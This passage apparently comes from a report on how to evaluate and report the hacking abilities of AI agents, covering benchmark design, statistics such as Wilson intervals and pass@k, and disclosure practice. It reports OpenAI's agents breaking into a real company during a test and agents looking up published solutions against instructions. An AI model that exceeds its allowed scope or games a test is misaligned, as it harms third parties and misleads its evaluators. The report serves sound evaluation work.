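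AISI limits tokens on its narrow tasks because, without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task has to be before they start to fail. It also uses a simple scaffold so that results stay comparable over the years. Both choices help measure progress, but AISI says they also understate what the models can do.

Missing context can lower scores too. A simplified network may contain few of the emails, wikis and diagrams that would help an intruder decide where to go next. An attacker may also start with information such as which software the company runs or which employee's password has leaked. Hints in AgentCyberRange doubled GPT-5.5's success rate on web flaws without any change to the model or the target, though they are more precise than most of this information.

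Grading can add to the underestimate. In the AgentCyberRange tests, GPT-5.5 found an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. The flaw might have let an attacker take control of the service, but finding it added nothing to the main score because it wasn't on the grader's list. In a real attack, it would have been more useful than most of the flaws on the list.

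We can't assume that these errors cancel out, because their sizes are mostly unknown and vary from one target to another. But an evaluator can draw a firmer conclusion from a success than from a failure. If an agent with a small budget breaks into an unwatched network, it can do at least that much against a similar network, and probably more with a larger budget. If it fails, the reason may be the budget, the tools or a missing piece of information, so the failure is weak evidence that a real network is safe. Neither result is much evidence of how the agent would do against a network with an alert security team.

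### How a matched comparison would work

The best way to measure these errors would be to run the same agents on a simple version and a realistic version of one attack, but no such study seems to exist. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* comes close because it has both separate puzzles and cyber ranges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and alias1, a specialist security model, each succeeded on 50% of the range challenges, while the older alias0 succeeded on 30%. But the puzzles and the ranges contain different flaws, so a difference between an agent's two scores could come from the flaws or from the setting. The hints in AgentCyberRange allow a better-matched comparison because the targets stay the same, but the hints change only what the agent knows.

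A range built from virtual machines would suit a matched study well, because the evaluator can save its state at any point. The evaluator would record a successful attack and divide it into steps. For each step, agents would start from the saved state of the network with only the information an attacker would have by then. The same agents would also attempt the whole attack, with enough time and tokens to complete it.

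Suppose the attack has ten steps and an agent completes each one 95% of the time when the steps are tested separately. If success depended only on these rates, the agent would finish the whole attack about 60% of the time. If it finishes only 30% of the time, testing the steps separately has removed something difficult, such as choosing the next machine or remembering a password from several hours earlier. If it finishes 80% of the time, the agent is recovering from failures by trying again or finding another route. Repeating the whole attack with a security team present would then isolate the effect of the defenders.

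This would still compare one artificial network with another. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that skills from a test environment can carry over to a real company's network. It doesn't show how often they would, because failed attempts on other companies may never become known. Authorised attacks like CISA's could provide a success rate if agents carried them out at enough organisations and somebody published the failures too.

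## What should a report of results contain?

Readers can interpret an agent's success or failure only if they know the conditions it worked under. When the AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results, it disclosed that a configuration error had given the models extra access. Without that detail, readers could have overestimated what the models achieved. A good report describes the conditions even when nothing went wrong, because very different tests can produce the same score.

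### A record of the test

The report should begin with what the evaluator wanted to find out. The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, puts the intent of the evaluation ahead of the method. An evaluator comparing two models might reasonably choose a different budget from one estimating what a patient attacker could do, and a reader who doesn't know the purpose can't judge the choice.

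The items below cover most of what can change a score.

| What to report | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| What the environment leaves out, such as defenders, other machines or built-in protections | Which real systems the result might apply to |
| Version of the environment and tasks | Whether two scores come from the same test |
| Scaffold and wrapper, including tools and prompts | How much of the work the software did for the model |
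| Internet access | Whether the agent could look up solutions, or lacked tools that a real attacker would have |
| Budget, and whether the agent knew it | Whether a failed agent was stuck or had just run out of time or money |
| Submissions allowed in each run | Whether a pass means one right answer or one right guess among several |
| When the agent got verdicts, and how detailed they were | Whether the agent found its own mistakes or the grader pointed them out |
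| Safeguards on or off, and the number of refusals | Whether a low score comes from weak skills or from refusals |
| Number of runs per task, and how the score combines them | Whether the agent succeeds reliably or only now and then |
| Excluded tasks, with reasons | Whether the exclusions raised the score |
| How the evaluator audited the runs | Whether a low count of shortcuts means that few happened or that nobody looked |
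| Pass rate and clean solve rate | How many passes are evidence of skill |

A report should give the versions of the benchmark and the model, which are easy to overlook. The original Cybench has 40 tasks, but Kassianik and colleagues used a variant with 39, so percentages from the two aren't exactly comparable. The model's version matters because a developer can update a model without changing its name. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends also giving the date the evaluator used the model.

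The description of the scaffold should include anything that changes during a run, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes. For example, the scaffold that Kassianik and colleagues used compressed an agent's memory whenever it filled 90% of the model's context window. It used the model provider's own compression method where one existed and a general summary otherwise. The scaffold could therefore have compressed two models' memories in different ways, and readers could not tell this from a report that gave only the scaffold's name.

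*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) would add how the environment resets, which passwords or other credentials the agent had, how often a person intervened, and whether the test affected other people or live systems. The last item matters because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during a test in July 2026.

Evaluators should also describe the settings they tried and rejected. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government institutes, advises documenting each change to the test procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on the test tasks and reports only the best one has partly fitted the prompt to those tasks, so the score would probably be lower on new tasks.

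### What a few runs can show

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent run, it succeeds in all 12 with probability $p^{12}$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which 12 straight successes would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78.$$

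Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that the success rate on this range is at least about 78%. They are weaker evidence against a rate of 80%, because an agent with that rate would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

For mixed results, the usual textbook margin of error works badly with so few runs. For 12 successes in 12 runs it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval is a better choice. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate in $n$ runs, the 95% interval is

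$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |

(The interval for 12 of 12 starts at 76% instead of 78% because the Wilson method is an approximation and allows for error in both directions.)

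An agent that fails ten times out of ten may still succeed in more than a quarter of future attempts, so ten failures are weak evidence that a network is safe. Small differences between models are also hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 early attempts, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. If we split these 20 results at random into two sets of ten, one set would have at least three more successes than the other about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these runs alone don't establish that.

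These calculations assume that the runs are independent. They can't account for a fault that affects every run, such as the extra access in Zero Energy, no matter how many runs there are.

### Average success, pass@k and new tasks

Two agents with the same average pass rate can behave very differently. Suppose each attempts ten tasks many times. The steady agent always passes the same three tasks and fails the other seven, while the erratic agent has a 30% chance of passing any task on any run.

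| | Average success | Share of tasks passed at least once in ten runs | Share of tasks passed in all of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Erratic agent | 30% | 97% | 3% |

The middle column is pass@10, which suits cases where an attacker can retry. The last column is $\mathrm{pass}^k$, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, with $k = 3$. It suits cases where a company wants an agent to do a job unattended every night. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) recommends reporting several values of $k$ because a single average can hide plans that work only by luck.

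A headline figure of "97%" for the erratic agent would be accurate if the report added "in at least one of ten runs". *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns against presenting the best of several attempts as a single attempt.

Per-task results also help developers fix the agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a fixed set of failures is much easier for a developer to address than failures that move from task to task. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their own study and want evaluators to report how much the results vary on each task.

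Running the same tasks more often doesn't show how the agent would do on different ones. With $m$ tasks and $r$ runs of each, the standard error of the average, treating the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{r}\right)}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in the agent's true success rate between tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of one task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. For the steady agent, all the variance is between tasks, so the standard error stays at 14.5 percentage points however many times it attempts each task. For the erratic agent, ten runs of each task reduce the standard error to 4.6 points.

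With ten runs of each of the ten tasks, the steady agent would pass 30 runs out of 100. An evaluator who treated those runs as independent would report an interval of 22% to 40%. But the agent would have passed only three of the ten tasks, which gives an interval of 11% to 60%.

The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction in its statistical report AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider set of questions they represent. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can separate the two sources of variance and estimate how hard each question is. It tested this approach with 22 models on three question-answering benchmarks, but not on agent tasks.

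Even a correctly calculated uncertainty interval for success on new tasks is valid only if the benchmark's tasks are like a random sample of the tasks the reader cares about. Cybersecurity benchmarks rarely meet this condition, because builders choose flaws that they can reproduce and grade. Zero Energy is a single network, so 12 runs on it can't show how much success would vary between networks.

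### One result, reported twice

Here is an invented result as a press release might put it:

> Model M hacks 80% of company systems.

A full report of the same result could read:

> The evaluators wanted to know how well Model M exploits flaws in unmonitored web applications. They used version 1.2 of a benchmark with 50 web applications, each in its own container with one planted flaw, no other users and no monitoring. They excluded five tasks whose servers no longer worked and ran the other 45 three times each. Model M (3 November version, high reasoning effort) passed 60% of the 135 runs, with a 95% interval of 49% to 71% that allows for differences between tasks. It passed 36 tasks at least once and 15 tasks all three times. In 18 of the 81 passes, it had looked up a published solution. Counting those passes as failures, the solve rate was 47%, with an interval of 35% to 59%. The agent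 used version 2.1 of an open-source scaffold with a shell. A wrapper showed the first 25,000 characters of each output and saved the rest to a file. Each run had a budget of $5, which the agent knew, and no time limit. The agent could submit three flags and learned immediately whether each was correct. It had open internet access and instructions not to look up solutions. The developer had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the model refused no tasks. A language model with access to the intended solutions reviewed every transcript, and a person checked all the runs it flagged and 30 others.

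The 80% in the headline is the 36 tasks out of 45 that the agent passed at least once in three runs. It includes passes where the agent looked up the solution, and "company systems" means single web applications, each with a planted flaw. Someone could shorten the longer version to the headline without lying. The longer version also lets a reader with a different purpose choose the right number, such as the 15 tasks out of 45 that the agent passed every time.

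### What evaluators publish now

Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026) covers several items in the record well. The company tested ten models on ten web challenges, with ten runs per challenge and a fresh copy of the target for each run. Every model had a limit of 100 turns and the same agent code, tools and system prompt, which the company publishes. Only a correct flag counted, and the agent submitted flags through a tool that immediately reported whether each one was right.

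The article doesn't give a limit on submissions, which a reader would need to know if any of the flags could be guessed. It doesn't report how often some models' safeguards made them hesitate, or any check for whether agents looked up solutions. Hack The Box describes the 1,000 runs as giving "a robust performance profile" of each agent. That is fair for these ten challenges, but ten are too few to show much about web security in general.

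*Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports November 2026 results from BB Arena, a benchmark of web and API flaws. (An API is an interface through which programs exchange requests.) The results cover 100 private targets, each with four stages that the agent must prove it completed. For every model, the leaderboard lists solved targets, completed stages, refusals, cost, tokens, time and the share of calls to the model that succeeded. It also separates first attempts from retries.

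Separating first-attempt scores from scores after the retry changes which model leads. Claude Opus 5 led after the retry with 22 targets, ahead of Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. But DeepSeek had the best first-attempt score, 17, so Opus 5 must have gained at least five targets from the retry. Opus 5's runs cost $923, and DeepSeek's cost $33. The Wilson interval for 22 out of 100 is 15% to 31%, so the one-target lead is no evidence that Opus 5 is better.

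BB Arena leaves a configuration (a model at one effort level) out of the ranking if refusals stopped it on more than ten targets. This removed 11 of the 31 configurations tested. The rule avoids treating refusals as a lack of skill, but it means the top-ranked model may not be the most capable one tested. BB Arena publishes the refusals separately, so readers can see which configurations are missing and why.

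Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Reed et al. (2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks. A similar check of their cybersecurity sections would be useful but doesn't seem to exist.

The main official guidance in the US is still a draft. NIST announced the first public version, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. In early December, NIST still listed no final version in its AI centre's news. Its voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

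Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST's draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors, limiting claims to what the benchmark tested, and taking particular care over internet access. According to the Princeton researchers' comment, the draft also suggests publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers want NIST to go further on transcripts because, without transcripts, nobody outside the evaluation can check whether an agent broke the rules.

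The International Network's document from July 2026 builds on the NIST draft but puts tests of agents outside its scope. It says that many of its practices still apply to those tests and refers readers elsewhere for scaffolds and sandboxes. NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different kind of test, which measures uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have a model's help. (SI stands for super intelligence, which NIST now uses in some titles where it used to write AI.) The draft is open for comment until February 2027. An evaluator of cybersecurity agents therefore has to combine several documents, none of which covers the whole record.

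### What to keep private

Nearly everything in the record is safe to publish. A budget or a submission limit doesn't help anyone break into a computer, so the risk of misuse doesn't justify omitting it. The decision is harder for tasks, solutions and transcripts. Readers need them to look for shortcuts and broken graders, but a transcript of a successful attack can show someone how to repeat it, and publishing solutions risks contamination.

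The same conflict arises over the prompts in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards. The paper recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Cybersecurity evaluators can do something similar in three main ways.

**Private tasks.** BB Arena keeps its targets private, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on hidden data, beginning with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Private tasks limit misuse and contamination, but outsiders can't find the broken ones. The tasks also aren't fully private if an evaluator tests a model through its developer's servers, because the developer receives the task descriptions. The evaluator should find out whether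 the developer stores them or trains on them. Private sets also tend to be small, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results for that reason.

An evaluator can delay publishing tasks and transcripts until vendors have patched the flaws and most users have installed the patches, or until a new set of tasks has replaced the old one. Until then, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the task files, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. Readers can later use the hash to confirm that the released tasks are the ones in the original report. This doesn't help readers who have to make a decision before the release.

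**Outside audit.** An independent reviewer can inspect the tasks and transcripts in confidence and publish a judgment on them. The reviewer should choose which runs to read, since a developer could otherwise supply only clean ones, and should be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and raises the question of how to ensure the results are useful. A report that mentions an audit should therefore state what the reviewer saw.

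These options work better together. An evaluator could publish the full record and the result for every task under a code name, let an auditor read the transcripts, and release the tasks after retiring the benchmark.

### When to retire a benchmark

A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer separates the strongest models. This now happens quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that models saturate tests "intended to be challenging for years" in months. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had beaten every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in strong agents, but high scores on Cybench and XBOW are consistent with his claim.

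An average score, whether high or middling, isn't enough to show whether a benchmark is saturated. In Hack The Box's test, most models solved nearly all the easy challenges and none of the hard ones, so the ranking depended mostly on the few medium ones. Adding more easy and hard challenges would not have separated the models any better.

Before retiring a benchmark, the evaluator should read the remaining failures. If two models score 95 and 97 on 100 tasks, the last few tasks may be broken, and repairing them would only raise both scores. If the tasks work and newer models keep solving more of them, the benchmark still measures progress. A tighter budget or a $\mathrm{pass}^k$ score may also separate models with similar average success rates, though these measure efficiency and reliability rather than the limit of what a model can do.

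When a new benchmark replaces an old one, evaluators should report results on both for a while. If they run the same five or six models on each, readers can see how the old and new scores relate and won't mistake a drop from 95% to 30% for a model getting worse. The set should include some weaker models, because if every model scores near 100% on the old benchmark, readers can't learn much about how the two compare.

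*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests benchmarks that generate new tasks as real threats change. This would reduce the need to retire whole benchmarks but make scores from different months harder to compare. Keeping a fixed set of private tasks in every version would let evaluators tell whether the models had improved or the new tasks were easier.

A retired benchmark can still be used to test smaller models, which may find it difficult. It can also help catch refusals and faulty wrappers, which are often the cause when a frontier model suddenly fails tasks that its predecessor solved. Finding these problems on the retired benchmark is cheaper than finding them on a cyber range where each run costs hundreds of dollars.
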